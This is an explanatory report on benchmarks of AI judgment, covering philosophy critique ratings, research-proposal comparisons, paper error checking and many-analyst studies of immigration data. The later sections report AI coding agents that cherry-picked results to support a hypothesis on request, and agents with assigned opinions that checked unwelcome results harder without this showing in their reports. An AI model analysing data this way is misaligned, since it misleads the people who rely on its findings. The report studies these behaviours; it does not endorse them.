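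A bad critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought", even though that premise only reports a belief. Anyone can accept that Aunt Dahlia believes the earth is flat without making any claim about the earth's shape. A good critique objects to the second premise, that all her beliefs are true. This premise implies that people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do, which is itself a moral claim.

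Three experts rated both critiques. Claude Opus 4, a leading model at the time, rated the bad one.

| Rating | Bad critique, experts | Bad critique, Claude Opus 4 | Good critique, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Strength | 0 to 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0 to 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Clarity | 1 | 1 | 0.9 to 1 |
| Dead weight | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single issue | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overall | 0 to 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95 to 1 |

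Both critiques accept that the argument is valid but object that one premise hides an "ought", so a judge has to work out which premise it is. Opus 4 came close when it noted that the first premise is grammatically descriptive, but it then decided that the content of the belief hid a moral claim and called the critique excellent. Its seven ratings were consistent with one another, so splitting the verdict into parts did not expose the mistake. According to Cooper and colleagues, this is a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong verdict without much thought. Techniques such as showing the model a few examples first made it reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these errors.

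The experts nearly all agreed on this case, so it is almost a question with a reference answer. Other cases require more weighing. One position recommends approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, partly because it lets voters be honest instead of strategic. A critique describes Alice, who likes A and B almost equally, is sure C will lose, and fears B will beat A. She should vote for A alone, which is a strategic choice. Four raters found the critique almost entirely correct, but their overall ratings were only 0.27 to 0.35, because avoiding strategic voting was just one of the advantages the position claimed.

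### The raters and their disagreements

The 2025 paper describes 951 critiques of 442 positions on subjects including ethics, decision theory, politics and AI safety. The positions came from books, blogs, students' coursework and other sources, and models wrote about half of the critiques. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the critiques, and five other people rated between 25 and 211 each. Rating a short critique took about 5 to 15 minutes.

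When two raters differed widely, they discussed why. A rater who had overlooked something could add a new rating, but the original stayed on record. Emery Cooper also rechecked the ratings that differed most from those of the strongest model judges. This could have pulled the human standard towards the models' ratings, but in a trial, rechecking with the models' ratings in view seemed to help little more than rechecking without them.

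The trial covered 52 critiques. Four people rated all of them and two more rated some. They rated independently first, then again after seven or eight hours of meetings, with instructions not to change a rating just because others disagreed. Most of the large differences shrank to 0.3 or less. The raters came to agree closely on the strength of one critique while holding opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct, which is the most direct evidence for the first thesis.

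Three large disagreements remained. One was over a critique of the position that poverty doesn't reduce anyone's freedom, because only interference by other people can do that. According to the critique, if one person is born without legs and another has their legs removed at birth by the government, it is odd to call only the second unfree to walk. Three raters gave the critique 0.70 to 0.78 overall, while Emery Cooper gave it 0.35. Its quality depends on whether the reader shares the intuition, and people's intuitions often match the conclusions they already hold, so rating the argument in cases like this is hardly easier than rating the conclusion.

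The dataset has since grown to 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings, according to Epoch AI. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the critiques. The 2025 paper had proposed getting second ratings or second checks for more critiques. The number of second opinions rose, but the average fell from 1.53 to 1.46 ratings per critique, so the larger dataset depends on one person about as much as the smaller one did.

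### Two ways of scoring a model

The 2025 paper's main measure, the weighted pairwise ranking error, compares critiques of the same position two at a time. If the model puts a pair in the same order as the human rater, the loss is zero. If it reverses the order, the loss is the difference between the two human ratings, and if it scores the two critiques equally, the loss is half that difference. The error is the average loss over all pairs.

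Suppose an expert rates three critiques 0, 0.35 and 0.95. The three pairs differ by 0.35, 0.60 and 0.95. A model that swaps the lower two but still puts the best critique first gets only the first pair wrong, so its error is 0.35 ÷ 3, or about 0.12. Swapping the upper two would give a larger error, 0.60 ÷ 3 = 0.20, because the expert saw a bigger difference between them. Reversing the whole order would give 1.90 ÷ 3, or about 0.63. Weighting errors by the size of the gap makes sense because a gap of 0.02 between two human ratings may be just noise.

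The newer LMCA score, which Epoch AI also reports, is the Pearson correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. A Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. If the model in the example rated the critiques 0.35, 0 and 0.95, the correlation would be 0.73, for a score of 73. Rating every critique 0.1 too high would not lower the score. Unlike the ranking error, the correlation covers all the critiques at once, so to score well a model also has to rate a good critique of one position above a poor critique of another.

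A model with perfect judgment would still not score 100, because the experts' ratings contain errors. The dataset's creators estimate a ceiling of about 0.85, or a score of 85, based on the agreement among raters, including the four to six people who independently rated about 50 critiques. If the errors are random, roughly 72% of the variation in the ratings (0.85 squared) reflects real differences in quality. The law students' ratings of GPT-5.4's legal answers were far noisier, partly because they fell in a much narrower range.

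The estimate only covers errors on which the raters differ, so errors they all share don't affect the ceiling. A model that learned Emery Cooper's personal preferences could in principle score above 85 without judging any better.

### Which models judge best

In the 2025 tests, GPT-5 had the lowest ranking error at 0.080, followed by OpenAI's o3-pro at 0.083 and Claude Opus 4.1 at 0.090. GPT-4o had an error of 0.146, and random ratings had an error of 0.173. Newer and larger models generally did better, and the order resembled that on general benchmarks, although Cooper and colleagues had wondered whether training models to please users or to be safe would make them worse at questioning accepted ideas.

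The resemblance is only rough. The margins of error, about ±0.02, were too wide to separate the top three models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, did slightly better than the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a second measure, which also counts how far the model's individual ratings are from the expert's, Gemini 2.5 Flash did clearly worse than its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Extra reasoning made little difference. When Cooper and colleagues switched on the models' "thinking" mode, in which a model reasons at length before answering, the error fell from 0.090 to 0.086 for Opus 4.1 but rose from 0.098 to 0.112 for Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the changes were well within the margin of error. Cooper and colleagues' best guess is that developers train this mode mainly on mathematics and programming, and that the training doesn't carry over to philosophy. If so, a model could rise in a ranking based on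 verifiable tasks without becoming a better judge of arguments. However, the prompt already told every model to think step by step, so the experiment compared some reasoning with more reasoning.

More recent results come from the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which researchers at Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published in August 2026. LMCA makes up 60% of it. Another 20% is ACCoRD, which tests whether a model's beliefs and preferences are consistent. For example, a model that gives one claim a 30% probability shouldn't give a 40% probability to that claim and a second one both being true. The index uses 567 of these checks, all of which the researchers approved by hand. The last 20% is DTBench, a multiple-choice test about decisions that reveal something about how similar agents will act, such as a choice made by one of two identical copies of a program. According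 to Epoch AI, its 407 scored questions all have objectively correct answers, and guessing at random gets 40% of them right. Another 130 questions ask about a model's attitudes and don't count towards the score.

Only part of the index therefore tests judgment without reference answers. A model can also give perfectly consistent answers that are all wrong. DTBench no longer distinguishes the top models, since Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of its questions correctly. If a model with perfect judgment would score 85 on LMCA and 100 on the other two parts, the ceiling for the index is 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100 = 91.

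Claude Opus 5 led the Conceptual Reasoning Index on 10 August with a score of 73.6 ± 2.1. It also ranked first on Artificial Analysis' general index at its release, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. Just below the top, conceptual reasoning scores matched general capability less closely. Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash were their companies' best models on many outside benchmarks, but in each case another model from the same company scored higher on the Conceptual Reasoning Index. Opus 5's results also show why skill with arguments shouldn't be used as a measure of overall judgment. According to The Decoder, it tended to answer even when unsure, and its hallucination rate was 50%.

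The August ranking is too old to help anyone choose among the models of late 2026. It predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which Artificial Analysis put joint first on its general index in September, as well as Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Cooper and colleagues found that scores on the index had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, so the newest models have probably passed 73.6, but the trend can't show which of them is ahead. They expected LMCA scores to start approaching the maximum around August 2027. In November, METR found that models still scored philosophical arguments worse than people do, which is consistent with that forecast.

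### Experts, style and the rest of judgment

The dependence on Emery Cooper is a weakness, but the 2025 paper lets us estimate its size. On the second measure, Cooper's first ratings in the trial differed from the group's final average by 0.123, Cooper's rechecked ratings by 0.077, and GPT-5's ratings by 0.169. The rechecked ratings were clearly closer to the consensus than those of GPT-5, the best model of 2025, but the first ratings were not much closer, and models have improved since.

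More ratings from the same group would not fully solve the problem. The raters know one another and have discussed their disagreements for hours, and philosophers from other traditions might find different intuitions compelling. Redwood built the index with Anthropic, whose model leads it. Nothing suggests this affected the scores, but ratings from an unconnected group would make the scores more convincing.

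Experts' standards can also change over time. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a three-year study of 16 philosophy scholars who assessed anonymised philosophical responses. As they became more familiar with AI and increasingly recognised its formal competence, they drew sharper limits around what they considered genuinely philosophical thinking. LMCA's raters could likewise become harsher towards models' critiques, since they can often tell the source from the writing even though the label is hidden. The risk is smaller for them because they rate how far a critique refutes a position, so their ratings depend less on what they consider real philosophy.

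A more serious problem is that a model judge could score well by recognising from the style who wrote a critique, while paying little attention to the argument. The critiques that models wrote are disproportionately weak, and the long ones that the researchers wrote are almost always strong.

Even a judge that does assess the argument is doing only part of an analyst's work, which also includes producing arguments. The Conceptual Reasoning Index does not score that ability, and a model that recognises the flaw in Aunt Dahlia's case once someone points it out might never have found it alone. LMCA could also be used to test whether models can produce good critiques. One model would write a new critique of a position, and a second would rate it after seeing existing critiques with their human ratings. Cooper and colleagues find the second model's ratings fairly accurate and hope to add such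 a test to the index.

LMCA is also a weak test of how well a model weighs evidence. Raters check empirical claims only where that is easy, and they give no credit for appeals to authority, so "most philosophers reject this view" gets a strength of 0. These rules are reasonable in philosophy, but on the immigration question, much of the work is checking empirical claims, and a good analyst would count the opinion of most specialists as evidence.

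### A judge trained on the ratings

A 2026 experiment, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, partly tests the worry about style. The researchers trained Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small model, to predict the expert ratings without writing out its reasoning. The model assigns a probability to each digit from 0 to 9, and its rating is the probability-weighted average of those digits. Training shifted the probabilities towards the expert's rating and, to a lesser extent, the digits near it, since the expert could be slightly off.

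The researchers divided the data into training and test critiques in five different ways. The trained model beat the original on the test critiques every time. It closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8 and often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5. On one of the five divisions, the usual amount of training cut the error from 0.111 to 0.076, and longer training cut it to 0.053. The original model evidently had more ability to judge arguments than its ratings suggested. A rank on LMCA may therefore partly reflect whether a developer has trained for this kind of task, although the dataset's creators limit this risk by sharing the data only on request.

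Most of the improvement came from rating bad critiques lower. On one set of test critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower, the original model gave 0.9 or more to 29% of those written by models and 10% of those written by people. After training, it gave none of them a rating that high. The original model may have rated bad critiques highly because their writing was fluent and confident. But the dataset's creators also deliberately picked some critiques that model judges overrated, which would produce some of this pattern.

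The trained model kept its advantage when the test critiques were reworded, which suggests that training had taught it more than to distrust a certain style. The results were less clear when the critiques were translated into Mandarin, because the trained model then did worse than the original model on two of the five divisions. Longer training on one division largely removed the difference between the languages.

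The check rules out memorisation of wording, but as the researchers acknowledge, some superficial cues survive a paraphrase. For example, the good critique of Aunt Dahlia's argument is much longer than the bad one and would probably remain so after rewording, so a judge that merely preferred longer critiques would rank the two correctly both times. A harder test would pair the style of the good critique with bad reasoning. Someone could expand the bad critique to the length of the good one, explaining just as carefully why the first premise supposedly contains an "ought", and see whether the judge still rejected it.

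## Proposing studies in political economy

Besides spotting flaws in other people's arguments, researchers have to think of studies worth doing. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) tested models on this with SnyderBench. The models proposed studies of American politics, and graders compared the proposals with published work by James Snyder, a leading political economist and Hall's former adviser.

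### How the comparison works

Hall and Myers asked 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, to propose an important causal question about American politics and a research design that could credibly answer it. The models received summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers as examples of good taste. Each model made 15 attempts, and over 260 of the 285 proposals were usable.

The graders were language models and PhD candidates in American politics, whom Hall and Myers chose partly because they did not know Snyder's work well. They compared two unlabelled proposals at a time, one from a model and one condensed from a highly cited Snyder paper. For the identification question, they judged which design would more convincingly answer its own research question. For the contribution question, they judged which proposal would teach us more about an important question or mechanism in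 American politics, assuming nobody yet knew the answers. Without that assumption, Snyder's older papers would have been at a disadvantage, because political scientists have known their results for decades.

A proposal can therefore win on its design and lose on its subject.

### Why a design is easier to check than a question

Hall and Myers found that early models tended to propose simple comparisons that could mistake existing differences between groups for the effect being studied. For example, a study of whether postal voting raises turnout might compare states that have adopted it with states that haven't. But a state may have adopted it because its citizens were already keen voters, in which case turnout would differ even if postal voting had no effect.

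Suppose a state makes every precinct with fewer than 250 registered voters vote by post. Precincts with 245 voters are probably much like those with 255 except in their voting method, so a difference in turnout is probably due to the postal ballot. Researchers call this a natural experiment because an arbitrary legal cutoff has sorted people into comparable groups, almost as a lottery would.

A sceptical grader knows which flaws to look for in such a design. Turnout in the two groups may have differed before the rule existed, or another rule may also apply below 250 voters. Data can settle both points, and most trained researchers would accept the answer. No such check can establish that postal voting is a better subject than campaign donations, because that depends on how much turnout matters and what researchers would do differently once they knew the result. Researchers can also use a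 perfect design to answer a trivial question, such as whether the colour of the envelope affects turnout.

### Strong designs and weaker questions

Graders preferred GPT-4's designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time, and models remained behind for nearly two years. Almost all the leading models released since January 2026 have beaten the published work on design, mainly because they learned to look for natural experiments. In *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化*, written for the Chinese news site DoNews, 杨 (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra won on design 93% of the time. Anthropic's newest models also beat Snyder, though by less than OpenAI's.

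Models did much worse on contribution. According to 杨, no model from before 2026 and no OpenAI model of any date won more than half of its comparisons. Only Claude Fable 5.1 did clearly better than Snyder, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below some lower-end models. Someone who chose a research assistant by its study designs would therefore have picked a model whose questions graders usually liked less than Snyder's. This is direct evidence of a split, because recent models rank differently on design and contribution.

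The ranking on contribution is uncertain, however. If each of a model's 15 proposals counted as one independent comparison, a model exactly as good as Snyder could easily score anywhere from 25% to 75%. A win rate of 93% is well outside that range, but many smaller differences between models could be luck, and so could Fable 5.1's success. If all 19 models were as good as Snyder and each had a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better by accident, the chance that at least one would do so is 38%. The true chance is probably lower, since most of the models seem to be worse than him.

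The choice of comparison papers also widens the gap between the two results. Hall and Myers picked highly cited papers, which sets a high standard for contribution because researchers tend to cite a paper often when they care about its question. The standard for design is lower because many of the papers are decades old and methods have improved since. Snyder's designs also had to work with data that existed, while a model's proposal only has to look workable.

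### Why the questions may have lost

Hall and Myers report that the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. They leave open whether models lack a sense of what matters or whether the quality of a question, in a field like political science, isn't a stable property. They also suggest that a good question may be what the economist Alex Imas calls a "relational good", something people value because a human made it. That explanation fits poorly with a blind comparison, unless the graders could tell which proposals came from models.

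Disagreement among graders can't by itself explain why models lost. If the graders had chosen at random, models would have won about half the time. But graders can lean the same way on average and still agree on particular pairs little more often than chance. If each grader independently preferred Snyder's question 60% of the time, models would lose 60% of the comparisons, yet two graders would agree on only 52% of pairs, compared with 50% if they chose at random.

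The graders may have favored Snyder because his questions sounded familiar. PhD candidates who have never read a famous paper may still have taken courses it influenced, which would make its question seem important to them. A model that proposed something equally valuable but unusual would then lose.

Model graders are a poor way to settle the question. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* found that small changes to an evaluation's set-up can produce very different verdicts on novelty, which is part of what a study contributes.

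Evidence from another field suggests that experts can agree to some extent about research proposals. For *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had experienced researchers compare pairs of AI safety proposals, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. The benchmark keeps only the labels in which the researchers reported strong confidence. Baig, Joren and Benton estimate that human researchers agree 77% of the time on its 92 pairs, while Claude Fable 5 matched the researchers' preferences on 60%. With so few pairs, 60% is only just distinguishable from guessing. The human figure would be lower if the benchmark included the pairs that researchers found difficult, and it measures agreement about whole proposals rather than their questions alone. Even so, it is evidence that preferences about research are not mostly arbitrary.

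Adding this kind of discussion to SnyderBench would be useful. If the PhD candidates still agreed no more often than chance after hearing one another's reasons, saying that models lack a sense of importance would have little point, since the graders would share no standard for it. If agreement rose and the models still lost, familiarity could still be the cause, because a shared education alone can lead people to agree.

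To test the effect of familiarity, other political scientists could rate how well known each question sounds, and graders could then compare only questions with similar ratings. Hall and Myers would also like to compare the models' ideas with ones Snyder hasn't published. If the models lost to the published questions but tied with the unpublished ones, the papers' influence would probably explain part of the loss, although the unpublished ideas might simply be worse.

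A more expensive test is to carry out the studies. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 expert researchers to carry out ideas from either people or models. Political scientists could do the same with research questions, giving each one an equally strong design. New graders would then judge how much they learned from each finished study, without knowing whether a person or a model had proposed the question. If they consistently learned less from the models' questions, that would be good evidence that models choose questions badly.

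### Errors and ideas in the APE papers

Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation), at the University of Zurich, uses models to carry out whole studies. From January to April 2026 it generated 1,000 economics papers on the effects of policies around the world. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) explain how models can check papers like these for errors. They classified mistakes and measured how many various model-based checkers caught. For example, a paper might include the claims that its data came from the US Census Bureau and that a policy raised some outcome by 15 percentage points. Each claim is either true or false, and a good checker should find out which.

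In July 2026, the best checker caught 99% of errors in papers with a single error. About eighteen months earlier, the leading models caught around 30%. Checkers missed more when a paper contained several errors, and their stated confidence was too unreliable to show when a person needed to look.

Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes The Economist's account of the results for the 1,000 papers. None was free of errors, and 842 had at least one severe error, which in some cases invalidated the main result. In a separate check of 100 papers accepted by the top five economics journals, models and a human reviewer found a grave error in about one in ten. The two checks used different methods, so their error rates are only roughly comparable. The 99% figure also measures missed errors, not false alarms, and any false alarms would make the count of 842 too high.

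These errors are consistent with the high scores on SnyderBench, because its graders read a plan while the checker examined finished papers, and a well-planned study can still have errors in its data or code. The APE papers also predate models such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

Counting a paper's errors doesn't measure whether its question was worth asking. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) scored ideas and execution separately for 912 APE papers and 41 published economics papers. On execution, the published papers averaged 4.38 out of 5 and the APE papers 3.84. The difference in ideas was larger and accounted for about 71% of the overall gap in quality.

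APE's method may partly explain the weaker ideas. Its agents search for natural experiments and sudden changes in policy, and 74% of the papers rely mainly on difference-in-differences, which compares how an outcome changed in places that adopted a policy with how it changed elsewhere. Starting from available natural experiments rules out many important questions before anyone considers them. The same trade-off could have affected SnyderBench. A model that looks for the cleanest design may study precincts with about 250 voters, and so win on identification but lose on contribution. Asking models only for a question, without a design, would show how much of the shortfall comes from the search for clean designs.

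Two other studies that Cowen quotes fit the contrast between executing a study and having the idea for one. Benjamin Kohler and colleagues had models reproduce 48 social science papers from the raw data and a description of the method. Where the results differed from the originals, the models and the human authors were at fault about equally often, but with better models, more of the differences came from human mistakes. Michele Zampa had a model referee grade 981 AI papers and 41 human ones, partly on the novelty of their questions. The AI papers scored higher in heavily researched fields than in others, while the human papers scored equally well in both. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 900 AI agents in 35 laboratories, whose research was rigorous but less novel than people's.

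### Choosing experiments for a fixed problem

Hall and Myers contrast their results with the research group P-Zero's claim that models now exceed human experts in "experimental research taste". *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. The benchmark gives the model its problem, so it tests only the last two. But a model in SnyderBench had to find its own problem, as did the models that designed evaluations for Kinniment and colleagues.

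TasteVal has eight AI research tasks, such as choosing data to train a language model. The model being tested describes an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it and reports a score, and the tested model decides what to try next. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100, a powerful chip for training models. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, who worked with the same coding agent and limits. The best expert attempt on each task is the baseline.

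The main result is a compute multiplier, which is the chip time an expert needs to reach a given score divided by the chip time the model needs. If the expert needs 20 hours and the model needs 10, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It cost about $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results, regardless of chip time, has doubled only every 14.6 months.

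This is strong evidence that the best models can choose useful experiments when they have a clear goal and quick feedback. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that it doesn't measure the ability to pick problems worth solving. In four of the tasks they also hid the scoring method and the validation data, so the models had to build their own measure of progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither drop is statistically significant with only four tasks, and the experts never tried these versions.

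The models rarely needed new ideas to do well. Jaffe and Sherburn ran a model-based classifier on 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found none with a component new to the literature. It found none among the experts' submissions either, so the tasks may not reward new ideas.

The transcripts also showed a weakness in how models interpret evidence. The strongest experts first repeated the same experiment to measure how much scores varied, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it had little way to tell a real improvement from a lucky run.

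## Contested empirical questions given to many analysts

Repeating an analysis can also show how much a conclusion depends on the analyst. A charity director who reads one report on immigration and social spending can't tell whether another competent team would have drawn the same conclusion from the same data. In many-analyst studies, researchers give many teams the same dataset and question, then compare their conclusions.

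### Red cards in football

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, asked 29 teams of analysts whether football referees are more likely to give red cards, which send a player off, to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. All the analysts used the same data on 2,053 players in the top English, French, German and Spanish leagues and the referees they had played under.

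Each team reported an odds ratio, which is the odds of a red card for dark-skinned players divided by the odds for light-skinned players. A ratio of 1 would mean the odds are equal. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect, meaning one too large to easily attribute to chance, and nine did not.

The teams' verdicts conflict less than they seem to. A team without a significant result hasn't shown that referees are fair, because its estimate may be imprecise, and no team found a significant effect in the other direction. But the estimates differ a great deal in size. The teams adjusted for 21 different combinations of other factors, such as a player's position. Adjusting for position also changes the question slightly, from whether referees send off dark-skinned players more often to whether they treat similar players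 differently. Silberzahn and colleagues found that the spread was not explained by the analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs, or other teams' ratings of the quality of each analysis.

### Immigration and support for social policy

The immigration question comes from a larger study, *Observing Many Researchers Using the Same Data and Hypothesis Reveals a Hidden Universe of Uncertainty* (Breznau, Rinke, Wuttke and colleagues, 2022). In it, 161 researchers in 73 teams tested the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policy. The teams used surveys taken in 31 countries between 1985 and 2016, which asked six questions about what governments should provide, such as health care and support in old age. They also had figures for each country's immigrant stock (the share of immigrants in the population) and flow (the yearly net change in that share).

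Seventy-one teams submitted 1,253 statistical models. With each team counted equally, about a quarter of the estimates were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, 16.9% were significantly positive, and the rest were not significant. The teams also stated 89 conclusions in words, with 16 teams drawing different conclusions for stock and flow. They rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these conclusions, supported it in 23, and said in 12 that the data couldn't test it. Rejecting the hypothesis usually meant finding no clear effect rather than the opposite effect.

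Breznau and colleagues then tried to explain the spread. They coded 107 decisions that at least three teams had made, such as which countries to include. These decisions explained only 2.6% of the variation in the estimates, and the researchers' expertise and attitudes explained at most 1.2%, leaving 95.2% unexplained. The design may have understated how much researchers disagree, because every team began by reproducing the same earlier study, which had found no clear effect.

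### Whether the teams' opinions shaped their findings

Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, used the same data but reached a different conclusion about the researchers' attitudes. Before the analysis, the organisers had asked the researchers whether immigration laws should be relaxed or made tougher. The average estimate was 0.014 for pro-immigration teams, −0.008 for moderate teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams. The 0.033 gap between the pro- and anti-immigration teams grew to 0.085 and became statistically significant after Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' academic disciplines, experience and size. Five research design choices accounted for about two-thirds of the difference.

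They argue that the 2022 study missed this link because its main analysis held the teams' design choices fixed, and opinions affect estimates through those choices. Similarly, comparing only drivers who went at the same speed would make impatience seem to have no effect on journey times.

*Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* (Auspurg and Brüderl, 2026) argues that the result depends on how Borjas and Breznau coded the disciplines. The coding effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams, and the link is no longer significant when those estimates are included. A blog post that quotes the comment at length, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, adds that 81 of 84 alternative models showed no significant link. Borjas and Breznau deny that there was a coding error and stand by their conclusions in their reply, *A Lack of Robustness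 in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026).

A gap that is small in the raw data and significant only after particular adjustments is weak evidence that opinions shaped the findings. But the critics haven't shown that opinions made no difference. Borjas and Breznau write in City Journal that fewer than one in ten of the researchers wanted stricter immigration laws, so any estimate for that group depends on a few teams. That is probably too little data to settle whether opinions affected the findings.

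### What a grader can mark wrong

If a benchmark used the majority view, that the hypothesis should be rejected, as its reference answer, it would mark 35 of the 89 conclusions wrong. These include the 12 conclusions that the data couldn't test the hypothesis, which may well be the most careful answer.

Accepting every answer would also be a mistake. When the organisers couldn't reproduce some of the 73 teams' results, they found coding errors, and correcting these changed some of the teams' conclusions. Published studies can have faults too. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had AI agents examine ten studies from a leading management journal. An agent objected that the researchers in one study had chosen their sample using a variable that the policy under study could have changed. The town study of immigration would have this fault if it surveyed only the residents who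 stayed after newcomers arrived.

The sociologist Katrin Auspurg has argued that results become more reliable when researchers compare only "justified" models. Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025), in *Reply to Auspurg*, answer that researchers often disagree about which models are justified. They give the example of the fixed-effects model, which here would compare each country only with itself over time. Many researchers use it to remove bias, but it can also make bias worse.

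Graders can still check whether the code does what the report describes, whether the method fits the question, and whether the conclusion follows from the estimates. The last check is easy to neglect, but in the immigration study, teams with similar results often drew different conclusions. The share of a team's results that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in teams' conclusions.

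### AI analysts and the human spread

Human analysts bring their own opinions, training and habits, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one factor. With AI agents, researchers can assign an opinion and keep everything else the same.

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the immigration data to Codex and to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Each agent did the whole analysis twenty times with no memory of earlier runs. The table compares their estimates with those of twenty randomly chosen human teams, counting each team or run equally.

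| Analysts | Significantly negative | No clear effect | Significantly positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human teams | 22.1% | 58.5% | 19.4% |
| Codex | 23.4% | 60.8% | 15.8% |
| Claude Code | 19.3% | 76.8% | 3.8% |

Codex's spread was close to the human spread, while Claude Code rarely found a positive effect. Claude Code supported the hypothesis in two of its twenty runs and Codex in three. However, the agents could search the web and the human study is well known, so they may have had some idea of the usual answer.

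Gao and Xiao gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading data for a stock market fund and asked them six questions about how the market had changed. The agents disagreed because of the same kinds of choices that make human researchers disagree, but over a narrower range. For the question about trading volume, whether the agent counted dollars or shares explained 95% of the variation.

### Assigned opinions and requests for support

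Alizadeh and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a prompt telling each agent that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy and that it favoured tougher immigration laws. The average estimate barely changed, from −0.008 to −0.007 for both agents.

Another version of the prompt left out the belief and asked the agents to try defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code then supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs instead of 2, while Codex went from 3 to 5. Claude Code's estimates changed much less than its verdicts, mainly because it drew conclusions from the estimates differently. Ten of its reports under the neutral prompt quoted a rule set in advance, such as requiring at least four of six estimates to be significantly negative, but only two did so under this version. The change partly reflects Claude Code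 following instructions, but an assistant with good judgment could have selected the most favourable results and still reported that the evidence as a whole didn't support the hypothesis.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) found much the same in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, which covers nearly 5,000 runs with four models. Their three datasets were the red card data, a trial of AI tools for programmers, and an American survey about television news and political opinions. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. But prompts that openly encouraged a search for favourable results raised the share of runs supporting the hypothesis by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, compared with prompts that called it implausible. An AI auditor with access to each run's full record rejected 57% of the runs with the most aggressive prompt and 23%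 of those with a neutral one. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

An assigned opinion had a much larger effect in a third experiment. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave Claude Code agents either a pro- or an anti-immigration view and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the hundred to report. The average gap between the two groups' reported estimates was 0.020, or 72% of the gap Miao and colleagues calculated between human teams with opposing views. That percentage is less reliable than it looks, because it is disputed whether the human gap reflects the teams' views at all.

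The agents' logs show how the gap arose. In the first round, both groups got nearly identical results, finding that countries with more immigrants tended to have slightly lower support for welfare. An anti-immigration agent took this as evidence for the hypothesis, while a pro-immigration agent suspected that other differences between the countries were responsible and adjusted for them. Both the suspicion and the adjustment were reasonable, but it is a fault to check a result harder when it is unwelcome, and nobody could detect this from either agent's final report.

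Miao and colleagues may have reached a different result from Alizadeh and colleagues because the two experiments were designed differently. Miao and colleagues compared two opposed views, made every agent search for ten rounds, and looked at the one result each agent chose to report. Alizadeh and colleagues compared one view with none and averaged all the models that each agent ran. Choosing a single result gives bias another way to affect the outcome, but it isn't the whole explanation, because the two groups in Miao's experiment had already diverged before the agents chose. A test for bias should therefore let the assistant search for a long time and then make it commit to one answer.

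### How unusual a result is

Miao and colleagues also propose a way to measure how far a reported result lies from what other acceptable analyses would find. They call it the m-value:

m = 2 × the smaller of (the share of acceptable analyses with a result at or below the reported one) and (the share with a result at or above it)

Suppose AI agents produce 1,000 acceptable analyses of the immigration data, and 20 give an estimate at least as negative as the one in a report. The m-value is then 2 × 20/1,000, or 0.04. A p-value instead measures how often chance alone would produce data with a result at least as extreme when the analysis is fixed.

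For the immigration question, 4,392 analyses passed an AI review for major errors, and they included both strongly significant negative results and clearly significant positive ones. The analyses cost about $100 to produce, so most research teams could afford this kind of check.

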